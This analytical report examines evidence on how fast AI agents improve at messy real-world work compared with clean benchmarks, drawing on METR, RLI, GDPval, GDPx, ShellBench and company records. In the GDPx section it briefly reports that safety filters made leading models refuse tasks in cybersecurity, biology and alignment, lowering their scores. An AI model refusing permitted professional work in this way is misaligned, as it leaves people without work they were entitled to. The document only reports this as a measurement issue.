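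The doubling time for computer use is also a rough estimate. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model, so it could not calculate how steeply success fell with task length. It assumed the slope from its own suite, a drop of about 0.6 in log-odds for each doubling of length, and calculated the horizon that would produce each overall score. If the true slope were 1.2, a given gain in log-odds would represent half as many doublings as METR calculated, and an apparent doubling time of four months would really be eight.

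When METR checked this method on benchmarks for which it had more detailed data, the method overestimated how fast horizons grew on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR says it is highly uncertain about OSWorld, and it lists getting task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena first among possible further experiments.

Self-driving has improved much more slowly than software. At the table's rates, the software horizon would double every four months and grow 64-fold in two years, while the self-driving measure would grow 2.3-fold. Driving is also high on two of METR's messiness factors, because traffic keeps changing whatever the car does and a mistake may be irreversible. Self-driving is the only entry in the comparison based on real-world use instead of a benchmark.

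Self-driving shows that AI can improve much more slowly in one domain than in another. This is some evidence against expecting agents to improve as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, but messiness may not be the reason for the slower progress. Self-driving is a single product with specialised hardware, and its performance depends on rare failures on the road. An office agent can also stop and ask a question, which a car in moving traffic usually cannot.

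METR draws no firm conclusion about real work from the comparison. It expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to use for training. METR says it does not know how large this gap is, or whether it is "a constant-factor or rate difference". It also suspects that developers tend to publish benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would leave slower fields out of the comparison. Management and nursing are two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and these benchmarks hardly measure the main skills of either.

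### Errors in human times

Errors in estimating how long tasks take people can also make agents seem to improve faster on one set of tasks than on another. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which includes only well-specified software repairs that a program can check. Agents' horizon doubled about every 70 days on these repairs, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024, so agents appeared to improve about twice as fast on the cleaner set.

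Kwa and colleagues suggest a different explanation: the benchmark's time labels may underestimate how long the easier repairs take by more than they do for the harder ones. METR counted some repairs as taking 3.9 minutes when they took its contractors 33. An older model that could just manage those repairs would get a horizon of 3.9 minutes instead of 33. If a newer model had a correctly measured horizon of one hour, the record would show almost four doublings between the two models when the true number was less than one. Such an error could easily make a slow trend look fast.

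Errors that affect all tasks by the same factor distort a trend much less. If METR's human times were all half their true length, every horizon would also be half its true length, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis that accounted for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human had completed.

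Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by about four months.

This supports METR's preference for trends over single horizons, but it applies to the suite as a whole. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time. A similar bias could distort a comparison of messy and clean tasks. If METR assigned its best contractors to the long messy tasks but not to the short ones, the long tasks would look too short, and progress on messy work would look slower than it was.

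### Patches that maintainers would merge

Scoring the same work in two ways avoids comparing different sets of tasks. A program can run tests on an agent's patch (a proposed code change), and a project maintainer can decide whether to merge it. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and violations of project conventions.

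A single rejection rate shows how much lower agents score when maintainers review their passing patches, but not whether that gap grows or shrinks over time. That depends on how maintainers' acceptance rate for passing patches changes from older to newer models. In the table, where all figures are illustrative, agents pass the tests on 40% of tasks at first and on 80% a year later.

| Share of passing patches that maintainers accept | Mergeable at first | Mergeable a year later | Gain in points |
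|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Falls from 60% to 40% | 24% | 32% | 8 |
| Rises from 40% to 60% | 16% | 48% | 32 |

If the acceptance rate stayed at 50%, even an agent that passed every test would produce mergeable work on only half of the tasks, although the doubling of both measures in the first row may look like equal progress. To exceed half, agents would have to write code that maintainers accept more often, which tests alone do not reward.

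Comparing gains in percentage points would be misleading when agents are near the maximum test score. If agents already pass 95% of the tests, their test score can rise by at most five points, while the share of patches that maintainers would merge could still almost double. Agents would then seem to improve faster by the maintainers' standard, although they might only be fixing faults that the tests never measured.

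The contrast with METR's August 2025 study, in which none of an agent's 18 solutions was ready to merge, also doesn't show progress. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, and the reviewers probably differed in how strictly they judged small faults. To measure a trend, the same maintainers would have to judge older and newer models' patches for the same issues, without knowing which model wrote each one.

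### Why progress might slow on work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can check, so the gap between agents' progress on clean and messy tasks may depend on how well the skills they learn transfer to other work. If those skills transferred fully, agents would also improve on messy tasks, perhaps with a constant delay. If they transferred little, the gap would widen for as long as companies trained mainly on checkable tasks.

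Progress has been uneven even within technical work. Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics, but not the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setup. However, Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. WeirdML V2 is also a clean benchmark with automatic scores, so it is better evidence about the effects of training than about messiness.

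METR split its own tasks into a cleaner half and a messier half, and agents improved on both during a period when companies were training them heavily on tasks that programs can check. This fits the view that skills carry over to messier tasks, at least mildly messy ones. But a program scored the messier tasks too, so the result gives little evidence about work whose quality only an expert can judge.

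### METR's results of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues examined this kind of work more directly in results METR published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

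In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An evaluation design is hard to judge because it may look sensible but fail to measure what it should, and its faults may become clear only after someone builds the evaluation and runs models on it.

The results on evaluation design seem to conflict. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. For example, it might be sound but cover something METR already measures. The two assessments may also have used different designs or criteria.

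The ratings show that the designs got better over the year, but a yes-or-no count of useful designs would show no improvement if the count had also been zero a year earlier. The improvement suggests that agents can get better at judgment tasks for some time before anyone finds their work usable.

Finding no successes in a small sample also doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If METR had judged 20 independent designs and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 designs, the limit would be about 3%.

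None of this evidence gives a rate of improvement to compare with the rate for clean tasks. With a doubling time of four months, agents' horizon on clean tasks grows eightfold in a year. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar might be more or less progress than that, since nobody has measured how far apart the two ratings are. According to Newsroom America's account, the philosophical arguments show only the gap between models and people at a single date.

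Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts' time is expensive, which limits the number of results, and their standards may rise as they get used to better work from AI. An evaluation design that impressed a researcher in 2025 might seem ordinary in 2026, and models would then appear to improve more slowly than they had. METR could reduce this problem by having the same researchers score a mix of designs from older and newer models, without knowing which model produced each one. Including some designs by people would show whether the researchers' standards had changed.

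## What do benchmarks built from real jobs show?

METR built its suite mostly from software and research tasks, and few of them have high messiness scores. Four other benchmarks start from real jobs or requests. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of freelance projects that clients paid for. OpenAI's GDPval covers reports, spreadsheets and other documents that professionals produce. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests agents on long assignments in simulated workplaces. ShellBench consists of personal errands, such as choosing a restaurant for four people.

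| | RLI | GDPval | GDPx | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks by experienced professionals, 220 of them public | Assignments in 11 fields, from 14 companies | 100 errands modelled on common requests |
| Messiness kept | Real briefs, no answer checker, human judges | Open-ended work, human judges | Information scattered over many files | Outdated and conflicting records, unstated requirements |
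| Messiness removed | Contact with the client, results that take months to judge | Most of the search for context | Real clients and real consequences | Live events, judging by a published example |
| Who judges | People, by majority of three | Experts who don't know which work is the AI's | Pass/fail or graded marks, depending on the field | An AI model (90 tasks) or code (10 tasks) |
| First best score | 2.5% | 47% | 12% | 62.5% |
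| Newest best score | 41.3% | 86%, from a different evaluator | No second reading | No second reading |
| Same tasks in between? | Yes, with better software and larger budgets | Yes for the public tasks | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The benchmarks give models different rankings as well as different scores. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. It came second on RLI with 21.3%, about half the leader's score, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. It passed 47.0% of attempts on ShellBench, 15 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra. A model's success at one kind of messy work is therefore a poor guide to its success at another.

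### How much messiness remains

The projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the only input is a voice recording, and the agent has to produce a one-minute animated advertisement to go with it.

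RLI contains 240 projects, selected from an initial 550 for being complete, reproducible and of professional quality. It excludes work that requires conversations with the client, such as tutoring, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. By METR's definitions, most RLI projects would get messiness points for their real-life source, human scoring and lack of an answer checker, but they would rarely get one for real-time coordination or a changing environment.

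Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed GDPval's tasks, which come from 44 occupations. One task is to write a report to a police chief on buying new duty rifles. It comes with the reference files and a detailed description of what the report should contain, which removes most of the need to look for information and much of the vagueness. The report's quality is still a matter of judgment.

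GDPx requires the agent to find the facts it needs. In its finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search about 2,000 files, according to the business site Under30CEO. A junior employee on such a deal would face much the same search, but could also ask a colleague where to look.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based *ShellBench* on more than ten million requests that people had made to AI assistants. They grouped similar requests and had GPT-6.1 Sol write a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then invented a computer workspace full of files to fit a scenario. Half of the workspaces contain more than about 188 files, and some include phishing emails. The requests are typical of real ones, but the workspaces are made up, so it is doubtful that the tasks would meet METR's *real life source* factor.

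In the dinner task, a saved web page lists a restaurant as open, but an email confirms that someone has booked the whole place for the evening. There is a reservation at another restaurant, but it is for the farther of its two branches. One guest can't eat shrimp paste, another can't eat sesame, and the host has to be back online by 8:45. All of these records are in place when the agent starts, and nothing changes while it works, unlike in Gaia2.

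### What counts as success

The evaluators of an RLI project compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement would have been high even by chance, because almost all of the agents' work failed when the benchmark launched. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95.1% of the time (0.025² + 0.975²). At an acceptance rate of 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time by chance, so measuring agreement again on the latest results would be much more informative.

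GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks, according to Under30CEO's account of SemiAnalysis's criticisms. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each expert independently picks the better of two deliverables with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82.

A model whose work was better on every task would win only 82% of the comparisons, and one whose work was worse on every task would still win 18%. These limits are rough, because real experts can also call a tie or differ in taste. At launch, experts preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model, to a professional's in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. Grading noise pulls scores toward 50%, so it would have little effect on that result, but it would hide much of the difference between a good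 model and an excellent one.

An AI judge would be cheaper than experts, but the RLI team found that theirs accepted too many projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to see this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

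ShellBench also relies on an AI judge for most tasks, but the judge answers narrower questions and can read most of the files without specialist software. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, decides whether a submission meets each of a list of short criteria, usually seven or eight. Koc and colleagues compared its verdicts on 278 criteria with those of human annotators and found 89.9% agreement (κ = 0.75). GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models tested, which creates a conflict of interest. It scored 61.4%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so any bias in its own favour did not put it first.

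An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so small judging errors add up. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria a submission met, a flawless submission on a task with eight criteria would fail 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). Koc and colleagues had the judge grade the same 40 submissions several times, and its grades for six of them were inconsistent.

All-or-nothing grading also makes some capable agents look much worse. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts at the dinner task chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision, which the task required. Most of these answers would have satisfied a user who just wanted somewhere to eat, though perhaps not one who needed to check the reasoning.

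Koc and colleagues rescored the attempts without the criteria on outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, and the much weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 21.1% to 34.8%. Including these criteria therefore multiplied Astra's odds of passing by 0.69 and DeepSeek's by 0.50, so the weaker model lost more by this measure. However, removing any criterion from an all-or-nothing test can't lower scores, and the agents still had the outdated files while they worked. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a stricter standard, and the harm done by outdated files could be larger or smaller.

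Some requirements are also easy to overlook. In another ShellBench task, the agent's plan had to make sure someone would pick a child up from school, and 422 of 531 submissions failed this requirement. Submissions that didn't mention the pickup also counted as failures. Koc and colleagues classify this as a safety criterion, although it partly measures whether the answer is complete. Of all the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing private information.

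### GDPval supplies the context and GDPx hides it

SemiAnalysis meant GDPx to replace GDPval, partly because GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs. The best models score around 85% on GDPval's public tasks and 12% or less on GDPx. This gap could mean that agents can do professional work but can't find the information for it, though it could have other causes.

The two percentages measure different things. On GDPval at launch, a model succeeded on a task if experts liked its work at least as much as a professional's, so a score of about 50% meant that the model did roughly as well as the professionals. On GDPx, a model has to meet the requirements of the task, and a human professional might not score 100% either. *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, from the French technology site Menow, adds that GDPx uses pass/fail marks in some fields and continuous marks in others, and weights all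 11 fields equally in the average.

The subjects differ too. GDPx includes chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Government was one of the sectors where Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on GDPval. The GDPx assignments also have a default limit of eight hours, so length may account for part of the difference.

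According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters also caused refusals that lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. It says GPT-6 Astra would come first without those three fields. But the filters can't fully explain Opus 5.5's low score. All models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Even if the filters had reduced Opus 5.5's scores to zero in all three affected fields, it would have averaged only 22% on the remaining six (12 × 11 / 6).

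ShellBench gives another reason to doubt that hidden context alone produces such low scores. Its agents also have to find their own information among outdated and conflicting files, yet GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, while it scored 9.6% on GDPx. This comparison doesn't isolate context either, because choosing a restaurant takes far less expertise than analysing a takeover, and 188 files are easier to search than 2,000. But it does show that an agent can succeed even when the files are disorderly.

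OpenAI's experiment with shortened GDPval prompts is a better test because it kept the jobs the same. GPT-5 did worse when the prompts gave less context, which agrees with the experiments on software repairs with missing details. But a shorter prompt may leave the agent to guess what the client wants, whereas the GDPx finance task requires it to find facts that are written down somewhere. An agent that is good at finding facts could still be bad at guessing what a client wants.

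SemiAnalysis could measure the effect of hidden context by running each GDPx task twice, once unchanged and once with the relevant files already selected. If agents still scored zero in law when given the right files, searching would not be their main problem. *WorkWorlds* similarly compared a full company environment with smaller ones.

### Tasks that models fail, and tasks nobody could pass

A benchmark that every model passes is of little use, so developers often try tasks on existing models and discard the easy ones. This lowers scores even if the remaining tasks are no messier than those discarded. Suppose a developer writes 200 tasks, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of them and 20% of the time on the other half. Its true average is 50%. The developer runs the agent once on each task and keeps only the failures, which will be about 20 of the easier tasks and 80 of the harder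 ones. On a second run, the agent would score

(20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2) / 100 = 32%.

The same selection can exaggerate later progress. A second agent that was equally good overall, but had unrelated strengths and weaknesses, would score 50% on the remaining tasks. If it came out six months after the first, the benchmark would show an 18-point gain even though agents in general had not improved. In practice, the effect would be smaller because different models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks.

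Koc and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias of this kind. Their automated review considered the difficulty and fairness of each finished task using attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which could have lowered those two models' scores relative to the rest. The bias may be much smaller than in the example, because difficulty wasn't the only criterion and people checked the tasks afterwards.

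The 14 companies that supplied the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI developers. They have a commercial reason to submit tasks that current models fail, since a low score suggests that developers need more data. They may also have sold similar tasks to the developers already, which would raise scores. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks at the first attempt, but these checks don't remove either source of bias. Similarly, Parsewave, one of the organisations behind ShellBench, has used ShellBench's method to build training tasks for AI companies.

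RLI seems less exposed to this problem because its projects weren't chosen by looking for what AI could not do. They already existed as paid jobs, and the listed filters are completeness, reproducibility and professional quality. The index does leave out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so it covers a selected part of freelancing.

A broken task can look like a very hard one. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis's screening flagged nearly half of the tasks in another popular coding benchmark as broken. If 40% of the tasks in GDPx were broken and no agent could pass them, a score of 12% would mean 20% on the sound ones. The zeros in law most need checking, because they could come from incapable agents or from criteria that no lawyer would meet. Having lawyers attempt the same tasks under the same criteria would show which.

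RLI and GDPval already have some protection against impossible tasks, because a professional produced a deliverable for every one. Koc and colleagues had two annotators check each ShellBench workspace and two senior reviewers check each finished task. That is careful for the field, since only seven of the 26 other benchmarks they compared with ShellBench reported that at least two people had checked every task.

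### The software around the model

The scaffold that connects a model to its tools can change its score a lot. Koc and colleagues ran almost every model in five scaffolds, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each combination. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a scaffold called Pi but 55.4% in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Nearly a fifth of Muse's runs in Claude Code ended without leaving any files, which looks more like a technical mismatch than poor judgment.

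Across the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, and the scaffold for less than 1%. But some of these models were very weak, and among the five best, the scaffold accounted for 16.5%. The scaffold therefore also matters to a company choosing among the leading models.

GDPx ran each model in its developer's scaffold where possible, so Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. This is close to how customers use the models, but the ranking therefore compares models combined with scaffolds, not models alone. Only 2.4 points separate first place from third. The choice of scaffold changed Astra's ShellBench score by four times as much, although such effects would probably be smaller in percentage points at scores near 10%.

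Repeated attempts can show whether failures come from bad luck or from the task itself. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of ShellBench tasks and at least one on 75.1%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be 24% and 95%. The model could therefore do most tasks either reliably or hardly at all. METR found a similar split for GPT-5 among tasks of about two hours. This means trying again will often not help.

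### Trends and single readings

RLI shows the trend best of the four, since agents attempted the same projects in October 2025 and November 2026. An agent called Manus led at launch with 2.5%, or six projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026, and Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Welingelichte Kringen reports that, according to the Center for AI Safety, the score doubles every three months. The first and last scores are consistent with this, since they are about four doublings apart in a little over 12 months.

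The doubling time is uncertain because the launch score is based on only six successes in 240 projects. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 1% to 5%, which would put the doubling time anywhere between roughly two and a half and four months. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that a percentage can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100. A score of 41.3% can double only once more.

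Part of the improvement came from changes in how the agents were run. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also supplied a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

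These changes make the trend a poor measure of progress in the models alone. They don't make it misleading about how much freelance work AI can do, because real users also get better software. Running one of the launch models under the newer conditions would show how much the conditions contributed. Some of the progress must come from the models or their budgets, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same update.

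The trend is good evidence that agents are still improving on open-ended work that people judge. It can't show whether they are improving as fast as on METR's tasks. Converting RLI scores into time horizons would require success to fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that it stayed flat or rose slightly.

The Center for AI Safety explains this by the variety of the work. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the agents can't do it, while some digital art that would take a person hours takes an agent minutes. The flat line is fairly weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, which leaves very few successes in each group of projects of similar length. Fable 5.2 completed 99, so a line drawn from its results would be more informative.

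RLI also suggests a large level gap, though messiness may not have caused it. The low end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was five hours. With β = 1, even a five-hour horizon would give the model a 30% chance of completing an 11.5-hour job, the median length in RLI. It completed 4.17% of the projects. But many of these involve 3D models, video or other work in graphical programs, and METR's 2025 comparison found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use. A horizon 40 times shorter than five hours would give a chance of about 1%, so weakness in computer use could account for the whole shortfall.

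When the benchmark launched, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. A clearer brief would not have prevented some of these failures, such as a truncated video.

GDPval has a real trend only for the year before its launch, when OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35%, according to Transformer. Later scores come from other evaluators with other methods. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models web access and a command line for the 220 public tasks, then compares their work in pairs to produce Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings show which model's work is better, but they don't by themselves give the share of tasks on which a model matches a professional.

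The public tasks have also become a less reliable test. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, tested models on the original tasks and on its own extension of the benchmark. Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original and 62.9% on the extension, and Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%. Harder new tasks could explain a general drop, but they don't as easily explain why Fable 5 scored highest on the extension when it had the lowest original score of the extension's top five models. Some developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public tasks. The rise from 47% to about 86% therefore probably overstates how much models have improved at professional work in general, even apart from the change of evaluator.

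GDPx and ShellBench each have results from only one date. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, but an update will show a trend only if agents also attempt the old tasks again. Both benchmarks tested older or weaker models alongside the leaders, but those results show differences between products at one date, and a small, cheap model from 2026 is not a substitute for a leading model from 2025.

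## What do company records of agents' work show?

AI companies use agents for their own research, so their records cover work that somebody needed done. In 2026, OpenAI published how often agents completed its researchers' tasks, and Google published a similar chart. These tasks keep much of the messiness that benchmarks leave out, such as vague requests and unreliable tools. Agents' time horizons appear much shorter on them than on METR's benchmark. But messiness may explain only part of the difference, because researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a person instead of timing anyone.

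### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI published its first results on 6 September 2026. They cover tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data include most of their use of agents.

An AI agent judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This probably removed some of the messiest work, because it is easier to tell whether a program ran than whether a research memo was any good. Leaving these tasks out could also change the success rates a lot. If 30 of every 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

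On 18 November, OpenAI published an update with results up to October. It used a new method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so its figures may not be comparable with those from September. In the update, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
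|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting only unaided successes makes these rates more comparable to METR's, since METR's agents work alone, but it also lowers them considerably. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If the same was true of the tasks behind the 13% for March, agents succeeded at more than 26% of them, counting successes with interventions. Not every intervention means that the agent was failing, since a researcher may interrupt just because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

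### Monitoring, coding and other kinds of work

Success rates varied more between kinds of work than between the two length groups. The table shows unaided success rates for August to October. The figures for monitoring, launching runs and inference code come from OpenAI. Those for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

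| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

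This order doesn't follow messiness in any simple way. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, which would probably count as having a dynamic environment under METR's definition because a run keeps changing while the agent watches it. They did worst at inference code, although a program can check whether such code runs and how fast it is.

Agents may also succeed more often at monitoring because, if most training runs have no problems, an agent that reports none will usually be right. Monitoring and inference tasks may also differ in length. On METR's suite, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. At that rate, inference tasks would have to take people about 16 times as long as monitoring tasks to explain the whole difference in success, for example four hours compared with 15 minutes. That is plausible for some of these tasks, so a table showing success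 by both length and kind of work would be much more informative.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that well-known charts of AI progress are misleading about real work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon, a model announced on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

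Naam estimates comparable benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Among models that METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a model's ECI score gives a rough idea of how it would do on METR's tasks. The resulting estimates are about nine hours, 33 times the horizon at OpenAI, and about six hours, 41 times the horizon at Google.

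These are extrapolations, but the gap only partly depends on them. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is four hours, which is 15 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

The gap is even larger for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Naam also notes that its authors had warned that benchmark and real-world times might differ, and that they have since updated their forecasts.

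The figures for OpenAI and Google are not directly comparable, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's success rates upward to allow for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and tool failures. Correcting for unsolvable tasks makes sense, but ambiguous requests and faulty tools are part of ordinary work. Correcting for them removes some of the messiness that separates the company data from benchmarks. Without the adjustment, the gap would be larger than 33-fold.

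Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### A rough horizon for OpenAI's tasks

The two task-length groups in OpenAI's update allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. Neither OpenAI nor Naam made this estimate. It uses the geometric midpoint of each group, 2.8 hours for tasks of two to four hours and 5.7 hours for tasks of four to eight hours, and draws a straight line through the log-odds of success, as METR's formula does.

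In March, the log-odds were ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21 for the shorter group and ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.90 for the longer one, so they fell by 0.69 when task length doubled. To reach 50%, or log-odds of zero, a task must be 1.21/0.69 = 1.74 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. The same calculation for October, with log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, gives 2.2 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
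|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely grew. How quickly agents appear to be improving at real research work therefore depends on which horizon is used, even though both are calculated from the same four success rates.

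This happened because agents gained more in log-odds on the longer tasks, so success fell less steeply with length in October. The flatter line put the 80% horizon much further below the 50% horizon, which cancelled most of the improvement. The 80% horizon went from a quarter of the 50% horizon to an eighth.

However, the change in slope may not be real. On METR's suite, the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. The best-fitting lines with that slope in both months match all four of OpenAI's success rates to within two percentage points. On these lines, the 50% horizon grew from 40 minutes to about 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon from eight minutes to 31, so both doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's did. Even with 1,000 independent tasks in each group, the change in slope would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

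### What shorter tasks add

Success rates on shorter tasks can help decide between these two versions of October. The flatter line predicts 77% success on tasks of 15 to 30 minutes, while METR's slope predicts 85%. For tasks of one to two hours, the predictions are closer, at 57% and 62%.

Naam's 80% horizon is in this range of short tasks, so it is an indirect check. His figure of 16 minutes happens to match the result from the flatter line, but he reached it after raising OpenAI's success rates, so the unadjusted figure must be lower. Agents therefore seem to do worse on short tasks than even the flatter line predicts, and much worse than METR's slope predicts. This supports Naam's view that OpenAI's agents are unreliable even on small jobs.

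A single 80% horizon for October is weaker evidence about growth, since it could follow either fast or slow improvement. To assess growth, Naam relies on OpenAI's monthly figures from June to October. OpenAI's internal capability index rose 16.4 points a year, according to TechRadar. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should double about every 3.7 months, so it should have slightly more than doubled over those four months. A slowdown that amounts to one missing doubling is hard to detect in such a short time, especially when researchers could change what they delegated from month to month.

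### Why small jobs still fail

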